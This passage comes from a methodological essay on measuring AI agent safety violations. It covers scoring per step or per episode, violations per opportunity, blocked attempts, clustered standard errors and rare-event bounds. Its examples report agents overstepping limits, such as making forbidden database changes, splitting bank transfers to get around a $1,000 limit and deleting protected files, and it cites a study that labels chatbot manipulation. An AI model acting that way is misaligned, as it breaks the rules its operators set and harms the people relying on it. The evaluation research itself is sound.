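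A tester can get closer to the any-violation rule by checking every change the agent makes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts an episode as wrongful if the agent makes at least one database change that is not on the task's reference list. This catches a forbidden change that the agent later reverses, but it can still miss violations that depend on the order of changes. In one airline task, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. An agent tried to change the flights before the upgrade, which the policy forbids, and only a separate safeguard stopped it. This method would not have caught the violation, because both actions were on the list.

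Reading the whole trajectory does not guarantee a better verdict than looking only at the end. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found this for forbidden database changes. Im ran 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench with two OpenAI models from 2025 and scored each with the final-state check and with a language model that read the transcript. Im reports that the final-state check passed 53% of episodes and the language model passed 96%. The two agreed on only 56%, although the language model gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it judged an episode twice.

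Much of that gap concerns whether the agent did its job properly, but 11 episodes are more informative about safety. In these, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. The final-state check marked all 11 as failures, while the language model passed them all. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. Eleven cases are few, but they show that a scoring rule and the grader who applies it can go wrong independently. Comparing databases detects a forbidden change that a reader can miss in a polite transcript.

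The human annotators also had trouble with the rule. In 65% of 120 episodes, two annotators agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to judge the state at the end of the conversation and disregard any missteps the agent had corrected along the way. This changed the question from whether the agent ever violated the policy to whether the final state complied with it, so the labels can't be used to measure how often the agent broke the policy and then repaired the damage.

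Conversations can similarly be scored on the final turn alone or on any turn. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the criteria, such as offering a suitable crisis line, and a panel of three language models checks only the last reply against them. Across 1,500 judgements, giving credit for a criterion met at any turn changed 202 verdicts (13.5%), 193 of them from "not met" to "met".

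Any-turn scoring is lenient here because most criteria describe something the model should do. Rein and colleagues' version is stricter about things the model must not do, so a model meets a criterion about harmful content only if every turn is free of it. An agent test that copied any-turn scoring without this rule would pass an episode if even one step was safe.

The final-turn verdicts also matched the clinicians' verdicts better. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.810 under final-turn scoring and 0.612 under any-turn scoring. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence for the final-turn rule because they had told the clinicians to grade the final turn.

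The better rule depends on what the tester wants to know. In 200 conversations where a model had recognised the crisis but missed a criterion about resources, 18% of the final replies gave no route to human help, such as a phone number or a suggestion to contact someone, but only 5.5% of the conversations gave none at any point. A final-turn score measures whether the last reply is adequate on its own. This is a stricter test of help than scoring the whole conversation, but it would be a very weak test for harm, because a safe final reply does not undo dangerous instructions given earlier.

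### Counting opportunities

Measuring violations per opportunity accounts for the fact that some tasks give the agent few chances to commit a violation. In Im's episodes without added safeguards, the same two models made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of shop episodes. The shop tasks contain comparatively few requests that the agent must refuse, which may explain the difference, so the low figure is little evidence that agents are safer in shops.

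*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) provides the numbers for both calculations. It applies a rule against spending more than $100 to 300 recorded runs from an earlier version of the benchmark, and 79 of them (26%) break it. Of the 221 runs that comply, only 22 contain a completed charge or refund, so most of the apparent compliance comes from runs in which there was nothing to comply with. Among the 101 runs in which money moved, 78% broke the rule. Neither percentage measures disobedience, because the auditors applied the rule to old recordings.

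Huang and colleagues apply this idea in their robot tests, where each rule has a trigger. For example, when a robot grasps an object, it must hold the object steadily until release, and each grasp counts as one opportunity to violate the rule. They divide total violations by total opportunities across all runs. They also report the share of runs with any violation, so readers can see where the two measures differ.

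On the harder set of tasks, violations per opportunity rose from about 3% in the shortest tasks to about 7.5% in the longest, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 12% to 60%. Longer tasks give the robot more chances to break a rule, which would raise the share of unsafe runs even if its reliability stayed the same. But the higher rate per opportunity shows that its reliability also got worse. On this evidence, a tester who applied the rate per opportunity from short tasks to long ones would underestimate the risk, even before counting any error from assuming independence.

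The two measures rank the control models in the same order, so a buyer would have chosen the same model using either one, but they can lead to different conclusions about progress. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training one model, which gave success rates from 17.8% to 54.7%. Violations per opportunity stayed between 4.9% and 5.5%. Violations and opportunities both fell by 26%, so the better-trained model committed fewer violations because it met fewer hazards, and it handled each hazard about as badly as before. The kitchen's owner would call this an improvement because there was less damage overall, but an engineer who wants the robot to cope with hazards would not.

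The denominator, the number of opportunities, depends partly on the agent's behavior. Failed robot runs covered less of the task than successful runs of similarly complex tasks, but contained more triggers because the robots retried and bumped into things. Harmless retries would lower the rate per opportunity. A robot that stalls at the start meets few hazards and can look safe by handling a few easy ones, so Huang and colleagues also report how many of a task's safety rules each run triggered.

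A rate per opportunity can also exceed 1, in which case it is not a probability. Under the rules on contamination, one contact with raw food could lead to several violations, and the rate reached 1.15 to 1.96. Opportunities are also harder to define in office work. An agent that must empty a folder containing a listed file clearly has an opportunity to delete that file, but an agent with a command line could delete a listed file at any step.

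### Attempts and completed violations

None of these rules specifies whether vₜ marks what the agent tried to do or what it managed to do. The two differ whenever a safeguard, a missing permission or a faulty tool stops an action. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) focus on this difference in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open-weight models access to a simulated bank, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments to get round it. In one setting the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through.

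On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when the bank allowed them. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as unsafe behaviour that safeguards hide from anyone who counts only completed harm. Their general point is sound, because a blocked attempt reveals something about the agent even though it leaves no harm in the final state.

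The two rates do not measure that gap, though. The bank blocked nothing in the runs behind the 41%, so blocking cannot explain why that figure is lower. The rates come from separate runs, in which the agent may have acted differently. In one reported example, the model tried to send $2,000 in one transfer with the blocking bank but sent two transfers of $1,000 with the permissive one. To measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, a tester would have to log attempts and completed violations in the same run, and also run the agent without the safeguard.

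Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so it affects step counts and episode counts differently. Suppose the invented file store blocked every deletion of a listed file, and the agent stopped trying to delete files in the folder after the first blocked attempt. The log would contain 8 attempts instead of 40 violations, and the share of unsafe steps would be much lower, but the share of episodes with an attempt would still be 4%. If the agent kept retrying, the log could contain more than 40 attempts, and the number of affected episodes would still be the same.

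### The case for steps and the case for episodes

Step-level scores are most useful for finding out what went wrong. An episode verdict of "unsafe" does not distinguish an agent that misread the keep list at step 2 from one that ignored it at step 12. *DistressBench* has an annex of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad responses. At least one violation occurred in 18 of the conversations, but the labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when the model first failed.

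Step scores also yield more data. The invented test has 40 violations to study but only 8 unsafe episodes. The 40 violations carry much less information than 40 unrelated ones would, so error bars that treat them as independent would be too narrow. A safeguard meant to stop a deletion must also judge that step before it happens, so a developer needs step labels to measure how well the safeguard works.

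Those labels have to be reliable, but in some settings they are not. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies. Agreement was close to chance, with a κ of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for specific criteria applied to final replies in the same conversations. κ can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every reply deserves the same rating. On another of the benchmark's criteria, the clinicians gave the same verdict 86% of the time, yet κ was only 0.21. The κ of 0.03 therefore does not prove that they were guessing, but Rein and colleagues withdrew the safety ratings and made no claims about individual turns. A program can label a deleted file without such disagreement, but whether the third message in a long conversation was safe may depend on what the fourth one added.

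For release decisions, the file store case supports Qi and colleagues' preference for episode rates. A company that delegates 200 clean-up jobs wants to know how many will end with lost records, and it helps little to know that most of the agent's commands were harmless.

Episode scores also depend less on what counts as a step. If the file-store agent listed the contents of a folder 20 extra times in each episode, the step pass rate would rise from 99% to 99.5%, though the same files would be lost. If it deleted all five files with one command instead of five, the 40 violations would become 8, and the step pass rate would rise to about 99.8%. Neither change affects the share of unsafe episodes. Comparing two agents by step pass rate is therefore risky, since one may issue more commands than the other. A developer could also easily raise the published rate without making the agent safer.

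Episode rates rise with the length of the task, as they did in the robot tests, so two rates are comparable only if the tasks are similar and have the same length limit. For an agent that runs continuously, the tester has to decide where one episode ends and the next begins, and a rate per day of use may be easier to interpret than a rate per task.

Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the number of episodes, steps, violations, and episodes with at least one violation. If those counts are 200, 4,000, 40 and 8, a reader can calculate a step rate of 1%, an episode rate of 4% and an average of five violations per unsafe episode.

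## Error bars when observations come in groups

The invented test has a violation rate of 1% over steps and 4% over episodes. Someone who wrote 50 new file-store scenarios and repeated the test would probably get somewhat different rates. The standard error of the step rate is 0.16 percentage points under the naive formula, but 0.69 when the calculation accounts for violations clustering within scenarios.

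### The design effect

Suppose a test yields n observations in k clusters of m each. Every observation has variance σ², two observations from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and observations from different clusters are independent. The sum over one cluster then has m variance terms and m(m−1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(sum of one cluster) = mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

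The average over the whole test is the total of the k cluster sums divided by n. The clusters are independent, so their variances add, and

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

Here σ²/n is the naive variance, and the factor 1 + (m−1)ρ is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles the width of an interval. If clusters differ in size, using the average size for m gives a reasonable approximation.

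The correlation ρ between two observations from the same cluster is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Each observation is its cluster's mean plus a deviation from that mean. Two observations from the same cluster share only the cluster mean, so their covariance is the variance between clusters. Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives ρ.

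The naive formula is right when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, the design effect is m and a whole cluster counts as one observation. Even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect is about 2 for clusters of 20 steps and about 5 for clusters of 80.

Some steps of an episode are more correlated than others. In the file store, steps 12 and 13 go wrong together, while step 2 is always safe. The formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in a cluster, because the variance of a sum depends only on the total of the covariances.

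Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

### Calculating a clustered standard error

Miller brought clustered standard errors to language-model tests in 2024, and later papers on the subject usually cite that treatment. If s_ic is the score of observation i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average, the formula is

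SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ].

The triple sum adds the covariances within clusters that the naive formula leaves out. A shorter way to get the same result is to take each cluster's total, subtract the overall average times the cluster's size, square the difference, add up the squares across clusters, take the square root and divide by n.

For the step rate clustered by episode, the expected number of violations per episode is 0.2. The 8 unsafe episodes each have 4.8 more, and the other 192 each have 0.2 fewer. The squared differences add up to 8 × 23.04 + 192 × 0.04 = 192, so the standard error is (√192)/4,000, or 0.35 percentage points. For the same rate clustered by scenario, the expected number per scenario is 0.8, and the two affected scenarios have 20 violations each. The squared differences add up to 768, which gives a standard error of 0.69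 percentage points.

| Rate | Units treated as independent | Standard error (points) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (1%) | 4,000 steps | 0.16 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Steps (1%) | 200 episodes | 0.35 | 4.8 | 825 |
| Steps (1%) | 50 scenarios | 0.69 | 19.4 | 206 |
| Episodes (4%) | 200 episodes | 1.4 | 1 | 200 |
| Episodes (4%) | 50 scenarios | 2.8 | 4 | 50 |

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The threefold gap mentioned earlier came from the reading test DROP, where the clustered error was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. Because the correction varies this much, testers have to calculate it from their own data.

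The cluster bootstrap gives a similar answer by simulation. For the invented test, it works as follows:

1. List the 50 scenarios, each with all its episodes and steps.
2. Draw 50 scenarios at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from the scenarios drawn, counting a scenario twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times.
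5. Use the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

To cluster by episode, the tester draws 200 whole episodes. Drawing individual steps would break up the runs of five violations and give the naive 0.16 again.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the score or the sampling scheme is complicated, as they often are in agent tests. For example, the number of violations per opportunity has a denominator that changes from run to run, and the bootstrap gives error bars for it without a new formula.

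### Choosing the cluster

The cluster should be the highest level at which the tester sampled units independently. The agent produces steps one after another, so steps are not independent. The four runs of a scenario start afresh, but they share its instructions and misleading file names. The scenarios were written separately, so the scenario is the right cluster for conclusions about other scenarios of this kind.

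If the 50 scenarios were variations on ten folder layouts, each layout would be a cluster, and the test would have only ten clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such reuse on mathematics problems generated from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software repositories, the correlation was typically only 0.034. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole pool raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

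The right error bar also depends on the estimand, here whether the result is meant to cover new problems or only the ones tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems of the same kind. For the same 99 problems, it was about twice the correct width, because it counted fixed differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

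A tester interested only in the 50 existing file-store scenarios would likewise need only the variation between runs of the same scenario. In the invented test, this variation is zero because all four runs of each scenario agree. But a fifth run might differ, so a standard error of zero would be too optimistic.

All 50 scenarios use the same file store and tools, so an error bar over scenarios does not measure how the agent's behavior would vary with different software, and no calculation can estimate that variation from this test alone.

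### Why more runs hardly help

Let B be the variance between scenarios in their average score and W the variance between runs of the same scenario. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

B/S + W/(S × R).

Extra runs shrink only the second term. In the invented test W is zero, so the standard error of the episode rate would be 2.8 points whether each scenario were run once or 400 times. Adding steps also has a limited effect, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, however large the clusters become. With 50 clusters and ρ at 0.25, a million steps give no more precision than 200 independent steps would.

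The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and repeats. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) consider 400 agent runs where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. The paper nevertheless recommends the naive confidence interval, which divides by the total number of runs. Its own analysis of the two kinds of variance shows why that interval would be too narrow.

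Zhou and colleagues estimated that even unlimited repeat runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. The study used single-turn coding problems and a low sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random, and agents may vary more.

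The naive error bar is most misleading when repeated runs of the same scenario barely differ. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses 225 short scenarios, and repeated runs gave nearly identical answers. Counting every run as an independent observation would have raised the sample size from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### What pooling does to findings about conversations

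Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined how many findings of the kind that get published would still hold after a proper correction for dependence. The findings are correlations in conversations between people and chatbots, so the numbers do not transfer directly to pass rates for agents.

Schessl collected 202 conversations with 11,639 turns and calculated 66 metrics for the turns, such as the shift in meaning since the previous turn or a running total of some quantity. A language model labelled each turn for three properties, including manipulative behaviour by the chatbot. Schessl then ran 113 tests for correlation between a metric and a label. When Schessl pooled all turns as if they were independent, 65 correlations were significant after a standard adjustment for the number of tests. Only 35 of them remained significant in an analysis that allowed for dependence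 between turns, a loss of 46.2%.

To survive, a correlation had to pass two checks. One replaced the number of turns n by an effective sample size,

n_eff = n × (1 − r_x r_y)/(1 + r_x r_y),

where r_x and r_y are the correlations between consecutive turns in the metric and in the label. The other was a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations.

The bootstrap caused every loss, since the formula alone would have kept all 65 correlations. The formula accounts only for *serial correlation*, the tendency of a value to persist from one turn to the next. The bootstrap resamples conversations, so it also accounts for differences in their overall level. About 40% of the variation in the manipulation label was between conversations, whereas serial correlation as strong as the label's would by itself have produced only about 3.5%.

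For example, one metric, a running total, had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turns, which is overwhelming evidence under a pooled test. When Schessl resampled conversations, the p-value was 0.059, just short of significance. The correlation within conversations was only 0.024, so the metric mostly distinguished between conversations and hardly tracked which turns were manipulative. This bootstrap responds to both sources of dependence, and Schessl does not claim to have separated them.

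To isolate the effect of serial correlation, Schessl simulated data sets the size of the real one, with no association between metric and label and no lasting differences between conversations. A test at the 5% level should find an association in about 5% of them. The pooled test found one in up to 70.6%, but only when both the metric and the label were extremely persistent. With label persistence close to that in the real conversations, its highest rate was 20.1%. The rate for the conversation bootstrap alone stayed between 4.7% and 6.3% throughout.

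If either series had no serial correlation, the pooled test also stayed close to 5%. This result does not carry over to pass rates, because the error of a correlation depends on the product of the two series' persistences, while the error of an average depends on the persistence of one series alone. For a long series in which neighbouring steps have correlation r, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the average is about (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what it would be if the steps were independent. In the invented test r is about 0.8, which implies a factor of 9 and a standard error of 0.47 points for the step rate. That is still well below 0.69, because a correction for neighbouring steps does not account for the agreement between runs of the same scenario.

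#### Limits and counter-evidence

The 202 conversations came from four German-speaking users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turns. Leaving out one user at a time gave losses of 43.3% to 67.5%, so the result does not depend on a single person, but four people can't represent chatbot users in general. The labelling model's input included a summary of the whole conversation and some of its own earlier labels, which may have made the labels more persistent. After seeing initial results, Schessl also decided how to treat undefined values at the start of conversations, and another treatment gives a loss of 36.1%.

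A finding that loses significance under the stricter test may still be real, because a stricter test also misses some real effects. Schessl tried to replicate the findings on 36 conversations held out from the exploratory analysis. Of the 35 findings that had passed the stricter test, 10 replicated, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the pooled test. The difference is in the expected direction, but many of these findings use related metrics, so they are not independent evidence.

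On three public collections of conversations between people, the same procedure removed 0 of 23 findings, 0 of 11, and 1 of 19 (5.3%). Each collection has at least a thousand conversations, and the labels, such as whether an utterance is a question, show little or no positive persistence. A fourth collection, of counselling sessions, has more persistent labels. In this collection, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the intervals of 24 correlations by a median factor of 1.7, and 4 of 21 significant findings lost significance.

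Dependence can also make a pooled test too cautious. In 18 of Schessl's 113 tests, the metric tended to alternate between high and low values from one turn to the next, so r_x was negative. If the label is persistent, the formula then gives an effective sample size larger than n. No finding in this data set became significant as a result.

The same can happen to a pass rate, as with the agent from the previous section that copies a password into every closing report. Over 200 episodes, the naive standard error of its 5% per-step violation rate is 0.34 points, but the clustered standard error is zero because every episode has exactly one violation. Naive error bars are therefore too wide when violations are spread evenly across episodes, although they are too narrow when violations bunch together.

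### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed. In a clustered test, the clusters are the independent quantities, and there may not be many of them.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. In small clustered tests, these intervals contained it too rarely whether or not they were adjusted for clustering, and the ordinary bootstrap did not fix this. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave the right coverage at every sample size.

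That comparison favours the Bayesian model somewhat, because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation when the data came from other distributions. They disagree with Miller mainly because Miller assumes a large number of questions, while they write about tests with tens or hundreds.

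Qiu measured the problem on real benchmark results, bootstrapping over templates for mathematics and over repositories for coding. Each test had a fixed total of 100 mathematics problems or 40 coding tasks.

| Clusters in the test | How often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true score |
|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% |
| 20 templates | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 82% |
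| 2 repositories | 53% |
| 1 repository | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width.

Statisticians have several corrections for small numbers of clusters. The simplest replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.01 for 50 clusters and 2.26 for ten. CR2 adjusts for the clustered formula's tendency to underestimate the variance. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in each resample and flips the signs of the deviations from the fitted values in randomly chosen clusters. These methods help, but Qiu points out that they still rely only on the clusters in the test.

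As an alternative, Qiu suggests that a team estimate ρ from earlier tests of other agents on the same kind of scenario, then multiply the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. For average scores on the concentrated tests, such intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. This estimate of ρ describes a typical system, but individual systems can differ considerably. On the coding benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems. A safety team should therefore recalculate ρ once it has the new agent's results.

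### When violations are rare or absent

The invented test has 50 scenarios, but all its violations come from two of them. A normal interval for the episode rate, clustered by scenario, would run from −1.4% to 9.4%, and the cluster bootstrap gives 0% to 10%. Both intervals include zero, which cannot be the true rate because the agent did delete protected files.

Both methods can fail more seriously when a test includes no scenarios that cause violations, because they then give a violation rate of 0% with no uncertainty. If 4% of all such scenarios lead the agent to violate the rule on every run and the rest never do, about 13% of tests with 50 scenarios would include none of that 4% (0.96⁵⁰). The methods' 95% intervals could therefore contain the true rate at most 87% of the time.

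Intervals designed for counts don't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is approximate, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least the stated coverage, but is wider than necessary. For 2 affected scenarios out of 50, it runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. If the tester instead treated all 200 episodes as independent, with 8 of them unsafe, it would run from 1.7% to 7.7%.

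The interval over scenarios estimates the share of scenarios in which at least one of the four runs had a violation. This share can't be lower than the share of unsafe episodes, so its upper limit of 13.7% is also a cautious upper limit for the episode rate. Its lower limit is not a cautious lower limit for the episode rate if some runs of a scenario pass and others fail.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own violation probability. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula instead, because an effective sample size is generally not a whole number of independent trials.

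If a test finds no violations in n independent trials, a 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p at which (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). Kaur's example is a benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful replies, which gives a bound of 0.57%. If the invented test had found no violations, treating its 200 episodes as independent would give a bound of 1.5% on the episode rate. Counting only the 50 scenarios gives 5.8%, and that bound holds however similar the runs of a scenario are.

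Clustering makes a result with no violations more likely. With a true episode rate of 4%, the chance of seeing no violations in 200 independent episodes is about 0.03%. If the episodes are instead four runs of each of 50 scenarios, and all four runs always agree, the chance is 13%. A developer could then report "no violations in 200 runs" with only moderate luck, even though the true rate is 4%.

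Kaur applies the same reasoning to people who attack a model by hand. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial, because the prompts are steps of a single episode. A second trial must start again with no state carried over and with a different operator or random seed.

### Error bars in current agent tests

Some agent benchmarks already cluster by task. One example is Chen (2026), *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, which measures success at customer service rather than safety. Chen ran four agents on 30 shop tasks from τ-bench, with several simulated users, two languages and three repetitions, giving 4,320 episodes. Chen's software scored the runs after the benchmark's own check had overwritten the database with the correct solution, so it counted many failures as successes.

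Correcting the mistake changed 1,244 verdicts from pass to fail and lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Chen calculated a confidence interval for this 28.8-point drop by averaging the change within each task and treating the 30 averages as the data, with a t distribution on 29 degrees of freedom. The interval runs from 18.8 to 38.8 points, whereas the naive formula would have given about 27.4 to 30.1. The design effect is about 50, so the 4,320 episodes provided about as much information as 86 independent ones.

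Chen compares agents by taking the difference between their scores on each task, then averaging. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, much of the effect of difficulty cancels out and the interval narrows. Miller recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. Before the correction, the leading agent was ahead by 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.38. Afterwards, a different agent led by 1.20 points, with an interval from −3.54 to 5.95. Both intervals include zero, so neither set of results identified a winner. Chen estimates that a comparison of two test conditions in this design would have a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 1.11 points and an 85% chance of detecting one of 4 points.

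In *EpiBench*, a test of agents on biological data, Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) ran each of 106 tasks three times and calculated intervals over tasks. The best system passed 45.0% of its attempts, with an interval from 36.3% to 53.7%. A naive interval, which treats every attempt as independent, would run from about 39.5% to 50.4%. In *ClawsBench*, a safety test, the interval was about twice as wide as the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 4.5. With five runs per task, the design effect can be at most 5, so repeating a task added very little information about new tasks.

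Schessl audited 30 papers on conversations and found ten that statistically tested data from individual turns. Five of these did not account for dependence between turns, four accounted for it partially, and one averaged each person's data before testing. The 30 papers were a convenience sample, so the proportions do not describe the whole field.

Developers' safety reports often omit the numbers outsiders need to make the correction. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none that described the dependence between trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not say how many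 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore put an error bar on the share of prompts that drew harmful responses, but they cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful or the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

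## Repeated runs and differences between scenarios

Each run of a file-store scenario starts afresh, so two runs resemble each other only because they share features such as instructions and file names. Each scenario s therefore has its own violation probability p_s, and its runs are independent given p_s. The runs are still correlated for a tester who doesn't know p_s, because a violation in the first run makes a high p_s more likely.

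Let p̄ be the average of p_s over all scenarios. The chance that two runs of a randomly chosen scenario both contain a violation is the average of p_s², which equals p̄² + Var(p_s). The extra term, Var(p_s), measures *scenario heterogeneity*, which is how much the chance of a violation varies between scenarios. Dividing it by the total variance p̄(1−p̄) gives the intraclass correlation ρ between runs.

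An average rate does not show how failures are spread across scenarios. The 4% of unsafe episodes in the invented test come from two scenarios that go wrong on every run, but the rate would be the same if eight different scenarios each went wrong once. In the first case, the agent has a specific flaw that a developer can look for. In the second, it fails occasionally and could do so in any scenario. Real agents tend to fall between these two cases. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test points. Fifteen points passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results.

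### The chance that every run passes

The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all of k runs of the same scenario pass, averaged over scenarios. *Pass@k* is instead the chance that at least one of k runs passes. It suits programming tasks, where a user can test several attempts and keep one that works. In a safety test, the chance of at least one violation in k runs is 1 − pass^k.

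If c of a scenario's n runs pass, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of k-run sets that contain only passes. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a coding-agent safety test with four runs per task, subtracts the same kind of ratio from 1 to estimate the chance of at least one unsafe run.

In the invented test, 48 of 50 scenarios pass all four runs, so pass^4 is 96%. Independent runs with the same 4% violation rate would give 0.96⁴, or about 85%. If the eight unsafe episodes had come from eight different scenarios, pass^4 would be 84%, close to the figure for independent runs.

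The independent prediction can never be too high when runs are independent within each scenario, because

average of (1−p_s)^k ≥ (1−p̄)^k.

For k ≥ 1, the curve (1−p)^k is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at p̄, and (1−p_s)^k ≥ (1−p̄)^k − k(1−p̄)^(k−1)(p_s−p̄). The last term averages to zero over scenarios, so the mean of (1−p_s)^k is at least (1−p̄)^k. With two runs (k = 2), the difference is exactly Var(p_s).

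If the average violation rate per run is p̄ and scenarios differ in risk, the formula 1 − (1−p̄)^k overestimates the share of scenarios that produce at least one violation in k runs. The true share lies between p̄, when some scenarios always fail and the rest never do, and 1 − (1−p̄)^k, when all scenarios are equally risky. This range becomes very wide as k grows.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a capability test with 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs overall. It solved 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 runs and 77 on none. If every task had the same 46.3% success rate, the chance of solving a given task on all 20 runs would be about two in ten million.

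The paper reports a higher pass^20 of 11.75%, using a plug-in estimator that presumably raises each task's observed success share to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, although one of its 20 runs failed. By the inequality, this inflates the result, because random error in the observed shares acts like additional heterogeneity. A safety team that used the same estimator would overestimate its agent's reliability.

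The average success rate may also rank agents differently from pass^k. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%).

### One task many times, or many tasks once

Suppose each user gives the agent the same clean-up job every day for 100 days. If 4% of jobs always go wrong and the rest never do, 4% of users will see a violation every day and the rest will see none. If every job has an independent 4% chance of going wrong each day, 98% of users will see at least one violation. The average is four violations per user in both cases.

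The two cases also differ in what a user can learn from clean runs. One clean run shows that a job is safe if some jobs always go wrong and the others never do. But if all jobs carry the same risk, the next run is just as likely to go wrong after a hundred clean runs as it was before them.

If a developer's agent handles 100 jobs, each drawn at random from a large pool and run once, the chance of at least one violation is 98%, however the risk is distributed across the pool. Each run has a 4% chance of a violation before its job is drawn, and the jobs are drawn independently, so 1 − (1−p̄)ⁿ is exact. For a fixed list of jobs, the chance is 1 − ∏(1−p_s), which is higher when risk varies between jobs than when every job has the average risk. Running each of the 50 invented scenarios once is certain to produce a violation, whereas the formula with the average rate gives 87%. Failures that affect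 only a few users may therefore leave the company's chance of at least one violation no lower than if the risk were spread evenly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the developer's problem for single replies. It estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful reply, and uses the product above to calculate the aggregate risk. The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of that risk, and a small test will probably miss them.

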